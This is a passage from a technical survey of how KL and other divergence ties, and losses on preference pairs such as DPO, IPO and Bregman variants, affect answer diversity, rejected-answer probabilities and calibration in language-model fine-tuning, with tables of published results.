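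Levinstein concludes that the Brier score is a bad measure of inaccuracy. Leitgeb and Pettigrew hold that expected accuracy overrides other virtues of a belief. But developers use a tie because they trust the base model to give far-fetched answers low probability, so the example counts against a squared-distance tie even if Leitgeb and Pettigrew are right.

### Ties that depend on ratios

An f-divergence compares the two models through the ratio of their probabilities:

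D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(y) f(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the optimum for any such tie with a strictly convex and smooth f. It multiplies each base probability by a number that depends on the answer only through its reward. For answers that survive, this number is the ratio t at which the slope f′(t) equals (r(y) − λ)/β, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

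No answer vanishes if f′(t) falls to minus infinity as t approaches zero. The usual KL tie, KL(π ‖ π₀), also called reverse KL, has f(t) = t log t, and its slope, log t + 1, meets this condition. Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, meet it too. The chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², has a slope of −2 at zero, so answers can vanish under it.

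However, it removes answers by a different rule than squared distance does. Answers with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so in the example C and D vanish together when β falls to 0.45. KL is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence, and it uses multipliers like the other f-divergences.

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, an answer is either right or wrong, so the optimum under an f-divergence tie multiplies the base model's probabilities by only two numbers, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. It therefore keeps the base model's proportions among right answers, and any two f-divergence ties that leave the same total probability on wrong answers have the same optimum. In the example, every f-divergence tie that leaves 2.7% on C and D produces the KL column of the table. If experiments find that forward KL preserves more variety than reverse KL at the same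 accuracy, the difference must come from how training falls short of the optimum.

### How close to zero is a trained model?

A softmax model can't give an answer exactly zero probability, even when zero is optimal under squared distance. The probability falls toward zero more and more slowly, because the gradient on the answer's logit is proportional to that probability. If the logits move freely, each halving takes about twice as long as the one before.

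The KL optimum never gives an answer zero probability, but it can make the answer too rare to matter in practice. In the four-answer example, lowering β from 0.715 to 0.1 leaves D with a probability of one in two million. In the OLMo 2 runs mentioned in the first section, a correct answer earned a reward of 10 and the KL coefficient was 0.01. If the penalty applies to whole answers, the optimum makes each wrong answer rarer, relative to the right ones, by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. No feasible amount of sampling would find such an answer, so the KL tie has removed it by the practical definition.

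Training rarely gets that far, and the software may not apply the penalty developers intend. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that several implementations of the KL penalty do not produce the intended gradient on average. The formulas above describe the intended effect of tying a model to its base, so the actual effect has to be measured in experiments.

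### Early experiments with other divergences

Maximising reward with a KL tie is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from a fixed target, the distribution proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) kept this target but trained small GPT-2 models towards it with four different divergences. They also tried other kinds of target, in thirteen tasks such as writing positive reviews, using a given word and producing more faithful summaries.

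If the model can match the target, all four divergences have the same optimum, but in practice they produced different models. Reverse KL generally gave the highest rewards and the least variety, forward KL gave low rewards and high variety, and Jensen–Shannon was a good compromise. On the task of writing positive text, training with reverse KL brought the model closest to the target as measured by reverse KL, but did not reduce the other three divergences. These differences persisted as the models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

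Go and colleagues also trained a model towards a target that it could match exactly. With reverse KL, variety still fell sharply at first, but it recovered as the model came to cover the rest of the target. This supports the idea that the loss of variety comes from limits on what the model can fit and from stopping training early, not from the optimum itself.

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) changed how DPO, which learns from preference pairs, ties a model to its base. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a public set of conversations. Accuracy in the table is how often the model told preferred answers from rejected ones; guessing would score about 50%. The last column is the share of two-word sequences in the model's answers that are distinct.

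| Tie | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

The α-divergences lie between reverse KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1. Variety increases down the table while accuracy falls. But the forward KL model's accuracy on the preferences was only slightly above chance, so it may have kept its variety because it changed less. A fair test would compare models with the same accuracy, for example by choosing β separately for each divergence, as in the four-answer example.

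### Divergences in training with checkable rewards

Since then, much of the research has moved to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where researchers often complain of *diversity collapse*. After training, a model is more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but often less likely than before to solve it at least once in many attempts. Some right answers have become so rare that they no longer appear in the samples.

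Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute the loss of varied answers to the usual reverse KL tie, or to having no tie, and propose forward KL or Jensen–Shannon instead. The starting model first attempts each training question eight times. Questions it answers almost perfectly are classed as easy, and the rest as hard. Training uses only the reward on the hard questions and only the tie on the easy ones, where the tie is computed on stored correct answers from the starting model. With forward KL, this amounts to cross-entropy training on the starting model's own correct answers, which the paper compares to rehearsal.

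The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after it was trained to write database queries in SQL. It gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt (choosing the most likely token at each step) and in at least one of 16 attempts. Bird is the benchmark the model was trained for, Spider is a different set of databases, and the last column averages six maths benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. In this experiment, it did not tie the model to its base.

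| Training | Bird, 1 | Bird, 16 | Spider, 1 | Spider, 16 | Maths, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no tie | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL, with rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, with rehearsal | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, reverse KL and forward KL did equally well at 16 attempts, and both did better than no tie. This fits the theory that the two share an optimum. At least on the task the model trained for, it does not fit the paper's claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss of variety. But on Spider and in maths, the new ties did much better than reverse KL. In maths, they preserved the starting model's score almost exactly, while reverse KL did even worse than no tie.

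The new ties use a different divergence from reverse KL, and they also rehearse answers that the starting model got right. This rehearsal could protect other skills whichever divergence is used. Reverse KL has to use samples from the model being trained, so it cannot rehearse an answer that the model no longer gives.

Many of the solutions that GRPO without a tie seemed to lose on Bird had only become rarer. With 256 attempts per problem, its score levelled off at around 75%, which the starting model had reached with 16. Applying both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon tie to all the training questions preserved more of the old answers. It raised the score for 16 attempts to 76.6%, above the starting model's, but lowered the score for one attempt to 57.4%.

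The pattern also depends on the model. After training on maths, the Llama model's average score on seven benchmarks, with many attempts allowed, fell from 55.1% to 54.4% with forward KL, 51.8% with no tie and 49.6% with reverse KL. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, every method raised the average, from 65.4% to 67.7% with no tie, 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its analysis of path-finding problems, variety falls continuously without a KL tie. A tie preserves some of that variety but lowers training accuracy. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the base model is already capable, but the tie can limit how much a weak model improves.

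### Why right answers disappear

The KL optimum keeps the base model's proportions among right answers, so something else must cause the collapse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) identifies sampling as a cause. Without a tie to the base model, the objective depends only on the total probability of right answers, so a model that always gives the same right answer scores as well as one that varies among a hundred.

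Common right answers turn up more often in the samples, so they get more reinforcement and become more common still. In 16 samples, a right answer with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a 1.6% chance. In most updates, then, a rare answer gets no reinforcement, and it loses probability as the others gain. In an artificial task with three right answers that were equally likely at the start, GRPO collapsed onto one of them, and chance determined which.

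A KL tie opposes this feedback because it favours the base model's proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the tie may still fail. As β falls, the KL optimum approaches the base model restricted to right answers. A language model may be unable to match that optimum, because it would have to coordinate its choices at every token so that no continuation leads to a wrong answer. Among the distributions it can represent, the most accurate often concentrate on a few safe answers. When β is small, accuracy dominates the objective, so training moves the model toward those distributions. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction.

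Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a stronger result about both KL and Jensen–Shannon ties. They group answers into strategies, sets of answers that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. In their tests, these sets roughly matched different methods of solving a problem. Each strategy has an effective reward, and the reward gap is the difference between the best strategy's reward and the second best's. For any share above zero, however small, there is a finite ratio of reward gap to β beyond which the best strategy leaves the others no more than that share in total.

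With a KL penalty, the ratio between two strategies' probabilities grows as exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. Suppose there are four equally likely strategies and one earns a higher reward than the other three. The best one takes 99% of the probability when the gap is 5.7 times β. With β = 0.01 and a reward of 1 for a right answer, a strategy reaches that share if it succeeds six percentage points more often than the rest. Jensen–Shannon, in its common form, requires a gap of only 4.1 times β. Forward KL requires a gap of 75 times β, because the losing strategies' probabilities shrink in proportion to β/gap instead of exponentially.

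The theorem allows the losing strategies any positive probability, however small, so it is consistent with the proof that a KL tie leaves every answer with a positive probability.

The theorem depends on treating each strategy as a single option with one reward. Suppose the four strategies succeed 56%, 50%, 50% and 50% of the time and β is 0.01. If the model can only choose between strategies, the KL optimum gives the first more than 99% of the probability. If it can also learn which answers within each strategy are right, the optimum keeps the right answers from all four in their original proportions, and the first strategy gets 27%. Real models are probably somewhere in between, because a model cannot reliably predict, when it starts on a strategy, whether it will make a mistake.

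In experiments by Huang and colleagues, all the standard methods, including GRPO with a KL or Jensen–Shannon tie, eventually collapsed in training for AIME 2026, a maths competition. Collapse here means a sudden drop in accuracy, not just in variety. Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% with plain GRPO, 43.3% with a KL tie and 40.0% with a Jensen–Shannon tie. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 9.2%, 9.2% and 10.0% respectively. Each model made four attempts at each of the 30 problems, so the difference between 9.2% and 10.0% is a single attempt. These results give little support to the idea that switching to Jensen–Shannon is enough, although the experiments did not fully test the rehearsal method of Li, Zhou and colleagues.

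### Ties that apply only where variety matters

Several newer methods narrow what the tie protects. Huang and colleagues give the model hints for four different strategies and add a penalty if right answers from one strategy gain probability faster than those from another, compared with the model before training. The penalty is a KL divergence from equal growth to the actual growth. Improvement that all strategies share doesn't raise the penalty, so the penalty doesn't hold back accuracy the way an ordinary tie does. With both the hints and the penalty, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for GRPO with the hints alone.

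*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) applies a KL tie only to the proportions among right answers, so the model is free to stop giving wrong ones. In its maths experiments, this worked better than an ordinary KL tie of similar strength. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead approximates forward KL within each group of sampled answers, so it doesn't need samples from the ideal distribution.

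Lochab and colleagues go further and push the model towards giving all right answers equally often, which puts variety ahead of fidelity to the base model. They report gains of up to ten percentage points on AIME 2024 with 64 attempts per problem. Under their objective, an approach the base model used in one of every thousand right answers would become as common as its most common one, whereas a KL tie among right answers would pull it towards one in a thousand.

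## How does the loss on preference pairs treat rejected answers?

For many prompts, such as a request for a joke, no program can check how good an answer is, so developers train on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The scoring rule behind the loss affects how strongly each pair changes the model and whether the pair ever stops changing it.

### DPO uses the log score twice

DPO starts from the optimum under a KL tie, where π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turns this formula around and solves it for the reward:

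r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over all possible answers, so nobody can compute it.

The next step assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing answer w over answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)). The sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same Z, so it cancels, and the probability is σ(u) with

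u = β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))].

This u is the pair's *margin*. It starts at zero because the model starts as a copy of the reference, and it grows as w gains probability relative to l.

The last step treats σ(u) as a forecast of the rater's choice and grades it with the log score. If the rater chose w, the loss is −log σ(u).

So the log score appears twice, once in the KL tie and once in the loss on the choice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, point out that the sigmoid belongs to it as well, as the log score's natural link for two outcomes. They then replace each part with something more general:

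- The tie can be the Bregman divergence of any proper loss. The constant still cancels, because it is the same for both answers.
- The loss on pairs can be any function that falls steadily as the margin grows. It need not be convex.
- The model of human choice can come from a broad class, which includes models where raters decline to choose between answers they find incomparable.

By their main theorem, any such pair loss can be combined with any such choice model, because some strictly proper loss connects the two. DPO is a narrow special case that uses the same local loss in both the tie and the pairs.

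The freedom is smaller in practice. The proper loss in the theorem has two halves, one for each outcome, but training uses only one and applies it to whichever answer the rater chose. If 75% of raters prefer w, the log loss leads to a margin of log 3, about 1.1, whatever choice model the developer had in mind. The sigmoid turns that margin back into 75%, but a choice model based on the normal curve would turn it into 86%. In their own experiment, which they call a toy, Zhou and colleagues compared three settings of a new pair loss with an exponential loss. The new loss won between 44.6% and 54.5% of the comparisons.

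### How hard each loss pulls on a pair

The pull of a loss is how fast the loss falls as the margin grows. The table gives the pull on a pair where the model strongly favours the rejected answer (u = −4), one where it is neutral, and one where it strongly favours the chosen answer.

| Loss | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, −log σ(u) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| Brier, (1 − σ(u))² | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
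| Spherical | 0.018 | 0.35 | 0.0003 |
| Plain probability, 1 − σ(u) | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the first pair, where the model strongly prefers the rejected answer, the log loss has twice the gradient it has on the neutral pair. The Brier loss has a seventh of the gradient it has on the neutral pair, so training with it does little to correct pairs like the first. The same pattern holds for unlikely target tokens.

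Whether pairs with very negative margins reflect the base model's habits depends on how the method defines the margin. DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so every pair starts at zero, even if the base model gives the rejected answer a million times the probability of the preferred one. A DPO pair reaches −4 only if training on other pairs pushes it the wrong way. Some methods leave out the reference model. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, compares the model's average log-probability per token for the two answers, so a pair starts far below zero if the base model strongly favours the rejected answer. The habits that tuning is most meant to change would then get very small gradients from the Brier loss and the largest gradients from the log loss.

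A pair at −4 may simply be a mistake by the rater. Such a pair does less damage elsewhere in the model under the Brier loss, because its gradient is small compared with those of undecided pairs. Given enough training, though, the Brier loss does not reduce the effect of wrong labels on the pair's own margin. Suppose the model correctly favours an answer by a margin of 4. Under the log loss, a correct label pulls the margin up by 0.018 and a wrong label pulls it down by 0.98, which is 55 times as hard. The Brier and spherical losses have smaller pulls but the same ratio. Every proper loss on σ(u) must have this ratio, e⁴, because a pair on which raters split 55 to 1 must settle at a margin of 4.

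A loss can completely ignore a minority of wrong labels only if its gradient is the same size at u and −u, as it is for the plain probability loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies such losses for mislabelled pairs. Like the symmetric losses for tokens, they are improper. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) keeps the log loss but corrects it so that its average over random label flips equals the loss on clean labels. This correction requires an estimate of how often labels flip.

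### The case for pulling harder on stubborn pairs

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, recommend the opposite of a Brier loss. They prove that when a neural network has a low loss on pairs, the usual losses don't guarantee that it ranks answers correctly. A network gives near-synonymous answers almost the same score, so the loss on such a pair barely depends on the network's parameters. A network that ranks the pair wrongly can therefore have nearly the lowest loss available.

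To fix this, they require a minimum margin γ, for example by replacing −log σ(u) with −log σ(u − γ). A fixed γ forces the model to score two answers differently even when they mean the same thing, so they make γ smaller when the answers are closer in meaning. On the hardest fifth of the ambiguous pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, Llama-3-8B ranked 70% of pairs correctly with this loss and 59% with DPO.

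Mohri and Zhong show that when a model can't reach the required margin on every pair, the guarantee is stronger for losses that rise more steeply as the margin falls. As the margin u falls, the log loss rises linearly, the squared loss of IPO (described below) quadratically, and the cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u)³, cubically. The gradient of the cubic hinge has magnitude 75 at u = −4, compared with 3 at u = 0. In a controlled test with a required margin of 1 and a small set of trainable parameters, final ranking accuracy was 71.6% with the log loss, 94.5% with the squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge.

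Bounded losses have the weakest guarantees in this analysis. Mohri and Zhong discuss the pair version of the family (1 − pᵃ)/a, which connects cross-entropy to plain probability, and note that it resists label noise but has weaker guarantees. Their proof covers any bounded loss, so it also applies to the Brier loss.

Steep losses concentrate training on the pairs where the model most strongly prefers the rejected answer. This is useful if most of those pairs reflect habits that are hard to train away, but if many are labelling errors, a few bad labels dominate training. None of these experiments trains on pairs with the Brier loss, so they don't measure this trade-off directly. Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure what else the model lost while learning the ranking.

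### When every rater agrees

If a share s of raters choose w over l, DPO's optimum makes σ(u) equal to s. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write this as

π(w)/π(l) = π₀(w)/π₀(l) × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β).

With s = 75% and β = 0.1, the last factor is 3¹⁰, so fine-tuning multiplies the odds of w relative to l by about 59,000. If all raters choose w, the factor is infinite for every β, so the best model never gives the rejected answer.

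Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with one label, so the labels for a pair are usually unanimous. A model flexible enough to treat every pair separately can keep lowering its loss by driving the probability of every rejected answer towards zero. With this loss, β affects only how fast the margin grows, whereas in reinforcement learning with a bounded reward it limits how far the model moves. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that this was the main complaint that led Azar and colleagues to develop identity preference optimization (IPO). Conflicting labels on similar pairs and early stopping both limit the margin to some extent.

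Like the log loss, the Brier loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows without limit, but its gradient shrinks faster. If the margin can move freely, it grows only about half as far under the Brier loss as under the log loss in a long run.

IPO drops the reward and maximises the probability that the model's answer beats an answer from a fixed source, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its optimum, in which π(y) is proportional to

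π₀(y) exp(P(y)/τ),

where P(y) is the probability that y beats an answer from the fixed source. Suppose that source gives w and l equally often and every rater prefers w. An answer facing itself wins half the time, so P is 0.75 for w and 0.25 for l. The ratio between them changes by exp(0.5/τ) and no more. The corresponding loss on a pair is

(d − 1/(2τ))²,

where d is the DPO margin without the factor β. The target for d is finite, and if d overshoots it, the loss pulls it back. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the contrast in the same terms: DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL term, while IPO's preferences are bounded.

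The next table shows how many times likelier the chosen answer becomes, relative to the rejected one, at each method's optimum.

| Share choosing w | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 59,000 | 3 | 12 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 99 | 134 | 1.63 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 148 | 1.65 |

IPO's target is nearly the same for a 99% majority as for a unanimous one, whereas DPO's target is finite for the first and infinite for the second. IPO's finite target can still be extreme enough to remove an answer in practice. With τ = 0.01, it makes a unanimously rejected answer about 5 × 10²¹ times rarer relative to the chosen one.

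IPO's loss is a Brier score. If p = ½ + τd, then (1 − p)² is the IPO loss times τ². This is a scoring rule only while d lies between minus and plus the target, because p is not a probability outside that range. The only difference from the Brier loss in the earlier table is the link, which is a straight line instead of the sigmoid. With the sigmoid, the Brier loss has almost no gradient on pairs where the model strongly favours the rejected answer. With the straight line, its gradient is largest on those pairs. How a loss treats rejected answers therefore depends on the link as well as the scoring rule.

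Zhou and colleagues list the square loss with a clipped version of this link, which flattens out past the target. Their framework excludes IPO itself because IPO's loss rises again at large margins instead of falling steadily. They warn that such losses can cause problems in optimisation.

According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, Azar and colleagues showed in a synthetic problem that DPO can overfit where IPO doesn't. Because IPO's target is finite, the reference model's strong preferences can remain after training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds the same fixed amount to the reference model's log-ratio for every pair. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one and τ is 0.1, a model with zero IPO loss still makes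 it about seven times as likely.

### Same optimum, different weights

Kim and colleagues keep DPO's tie between reward and policy, and its optimum, but change the loss on pairs. They write R for exp(−u), the model's odds that the rater chose l, and fit it to the odds in the data with a Bregman divergence. Each convex function h defines a different divergence and so a different loss, and they call this family Bregman preference optimization (BPO). A model with enough capacity reaches DPO's optimum under all of these losses. For a single pair, the gradient has the same direction under every loss and differs only in size, which changes how much weight each pair gets in a batch.

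The Brier loss on σ(u) belongs to this family, with h(R) = 1/(2(1 + R)), although Kim and colleagues didn't test it. They recommend a member at the opposite extreme, which they call scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA). Its pull is

(exp(−(λ + 1)u) + exp(λu)) / 4.

SBA has the same pull as DPO at zero margin, where every pair starts. With λ = 0, its pull is 13.9 at u = −4 and 0.25 at u = 4, compared with 0.98 and 0.018 for DPO. With λ above 0, the pull on a pair that the model already gets right increases with the margin. SBA therefore keeps pushing a rejected answer down even after the model gets the pair right, which should lower rejected answers faster than DPO does on unanimous pairs.

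Kim and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on a public dialogue dataset from Anthropic and had GPT-4 judge the results. KLIEP and LSIF in the table are older members of the family.

| Training | Wins against the dataset's preferred answers (%) | Wins against the starting model (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.5 | – | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.90 |
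| LSIF | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.91 |
| SBA | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 |

SBA won more often than DPO and lost about 30% less of the starting model's entropy. Switching to forward KL to keep the model close to the starting model, as f-DPO does, preserved more entropy (3.35) but won only 34.5% of comparisons with the preferred answers. On a summarisation task with a different model, BPO won 61% of comparisons with the preferred summaries and DPO won 47%, and BPO again had higher entropy.

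These results suggest that reweighting pairs can improve quality and variety together. But all the win rates in the table are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with about 200 comparisons each. At that sample size, a gap of 8.5 points is less than two standard errors. SBA also gives every pair more weight than DPO does once training is under way, so it changes the model more at the same learning rate. Training DPO for longer or at a higher learning rate might have closed part of the gap in win rate, though probably not the gap in entropy.

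BPO's best-known result is a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 48.2% for DPO and 46.8% for IPO. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own, and the win rate is adjusted for length because judges favour long answers. However, the BPO model used SimPO's margin, without a reference model, and SimPO alone scored 53.7%, so the change of loss added 2.2 points. With Mistral-7B, the same change added 4.0 points to DPO and 2.2 to SimPO.

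### The squeezing effect

All these losses compare the chosen answer with the rejected one, and none determines what happens to the thousands of other answers the base model might have given. When training makes a rejected answer less likely, the probability it loses usually goes to those other answers rather than to the chosen one.

Training pushes down a token by reversing the cross-entropy gradient. The token's logit falls in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to that other token's probability, so the most probable of them rises most. The table shows one step of size 1 on the four-token prediction from the earlier section.

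| Token | Before | After pushing down the fourth token | After pushing down the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

When the loss pushes down the most likely token, all the alternatives gain probability. Pushing down a token that is already unlikely frees almost no probability, yet the most likely token gains ten percentage points, nearly all of it from two tokens that were not in the example. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. In a simple model with fixed features, the pushed-down token provably falls and the most likely other token provably rises. The effect is worse when the rejected token is less likely and when the prediction is more concentrated.

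DPO lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer and raises that of the chosen answer with equal weight. When both changes apply in the same context, their effects on all other tokens cancel exactly. But the two answers share a context only until they first differ. After that, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so the cancellation weakens, and the squeezing accumulates over long answers and many pairs.

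Ren uses this to explain an odd result seen by several groups, that the preferred answers themselves become less likely in long DPO runs. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Ren trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. With continued DPO training, both chosen and rejected answers lost probability, and so did random sentences that resembled neither. The sequence that gained probability was the one made of the model's most likely token at each position. A model in this state tends to repeat itself, and in one of Ren's examples it thanks the user over and over.

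Training on preference pairs makes a base model's unusual but harmless answers rarer, even though they appear in no pair and no rater rejected them. Lowering the probability of rejected answers shifts probability towards the answers the base model already gave most often. The optimum of the loss doesn't explain this effect.

A fall in the probability of preferred answers is not always harmful, however. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and hinge losses. Neither higher probabilities for preferred answers nor wider margins reliably led to better performance. Slightly lower probabilities often went with more varied output and better results on new prompts. The warning sign was falling entropy among the ten most likely tokens, which suggested that other tokens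 were displacing those in the preferred answers.

### Which losses weaken the squeezing?

A pair loss that depends only on the margin multiplies the whole gradient for the pair by one number, so it can't change where the probability goes in a single step. It can weaken the squeezing only by giving less weight to pairs whose rejected answer is already unlikely, or by stopping sooner.

By that reasoning, IPO should help because it stops at its target, and the Brier loss should help because its pull at u = 4 is a thirtieth of DPO's. SBA should make the problem worse because it keeps pulling at wide margins. Yet Kim and colleagues found higher entropy with SBA than with DPO, so either the reasoning is incomplete or average entropy doesn't capture the effect. They did not track the probabilities of chosen and unrelated answers.

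*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports how the log-probabilities of answers changed during preference tuning of Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives these changes in natural log units. The last column covers answers unrelated to the preference pair.

| Method | Chosen minus rejected | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
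| Ren's extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

After DPO, an unrelated answer was on average about a trillion times less likely than before. It was about 2,500 times less likely after IPO and about four times less likely after gated DPO. These ratios are for exact texts, whose probabilities are tiny to begin with, so they overstate how much rarer a whole kind of answer becomes. Still, IPO's squared loss clearly preserved unrelated answers much better than DPO's log loss.

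The gap between chosen and rejected answers can't fully explain the ranking. IPO and gated DPO ended with the same gap but differed by more than six log units on unrelated answers. DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term on the same schedule for every pair, hardly helped. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit reward towards a fixed target, so it has a finite goal, as IPO does.

Ren's remedy keeps the loss the same but adds the rejected answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, so that they are no longer unlikely when DPO begins to push them down. Before DPO, the model trained this way was slightly worse than an ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. In Mouiche and Bahi's test the same remedy did not stop the chosen answers from becoming less likely, so its benefit seems to depend on the setup.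 Ren also expects less squeezing when the rejected answers come from the current model, since a model rarely gives its own answers a very low probability.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes the optimiser and keeps the loss and data the same. It traces the squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where the effect of pushing down a rejected answer grows fastest. The method computes each gradient at slightly shifted output-layer parameters, which slows this growth. With GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, it raised the probability of chosen answers and kept the model's most probable answers from becoming more probable.

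Gated DPO acts most directly on the cause. It multiplies the rejected answer's term in the margin by a gate,

g = 1/(1 + exp(−50(s − 0.1))),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the rejected answer's tokens. At s = 0.2 the gate is almost fully open, at 0.99. At 0.1 it is 0.5, at 0.05 it is 0.08, and it never falls below 0.007. Training therefore pushes down a rejected answer at nearly full strength while the answer is likely, and almost stops once it is rare. The gate has a second effect. It keeps the margin smaller, so the loss goes on pulling the chosen answer up for longer. Mouiche and Bahi added the same gate to IPO, and the chosen answers went from a slight loss to a slight gain.

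The gate is close to ideal for keeping the base model's harmless variety, but it is a compromise for harmful answers. DPO on unanimous pairs keeps pushing a rejected answer's probability towards zero, which harms unrelated answers. The gate spares them by weakening that push while the rejected answer still has some probability, so a dangerous answer is more likely to be reweighted than removed.

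## What changes when the scoring rule is used as the reward?

After pretraining, many base models are roughly *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which they give a 70% probability are correct. Cross-entropy encourages calibration, as any strictly proper loss would, but later training often damages it. Several groups now try to prevent this damage by using a scoring rule as part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

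"Confidence" here can mean a model's *answer probability* or its *stated confidence*. The answer probability comes from the model's token probabilities, and one can estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how many agree. The stated confidence is a number the model writes in its reply, such as "80% sure". The two may differ, and a reward that improves one may leave the other unchanged.

### How tuning damages calibration

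*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studies answer probabilities, counting answers with the same meaning as one. In nearly all its experiments with direct answers, base models were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. When they reasoned step by step before answering maths questions, they became miscalibrated. According to the paper, this is because calibration depends on whether the model can predict how likely each final answer is before it starts to write.

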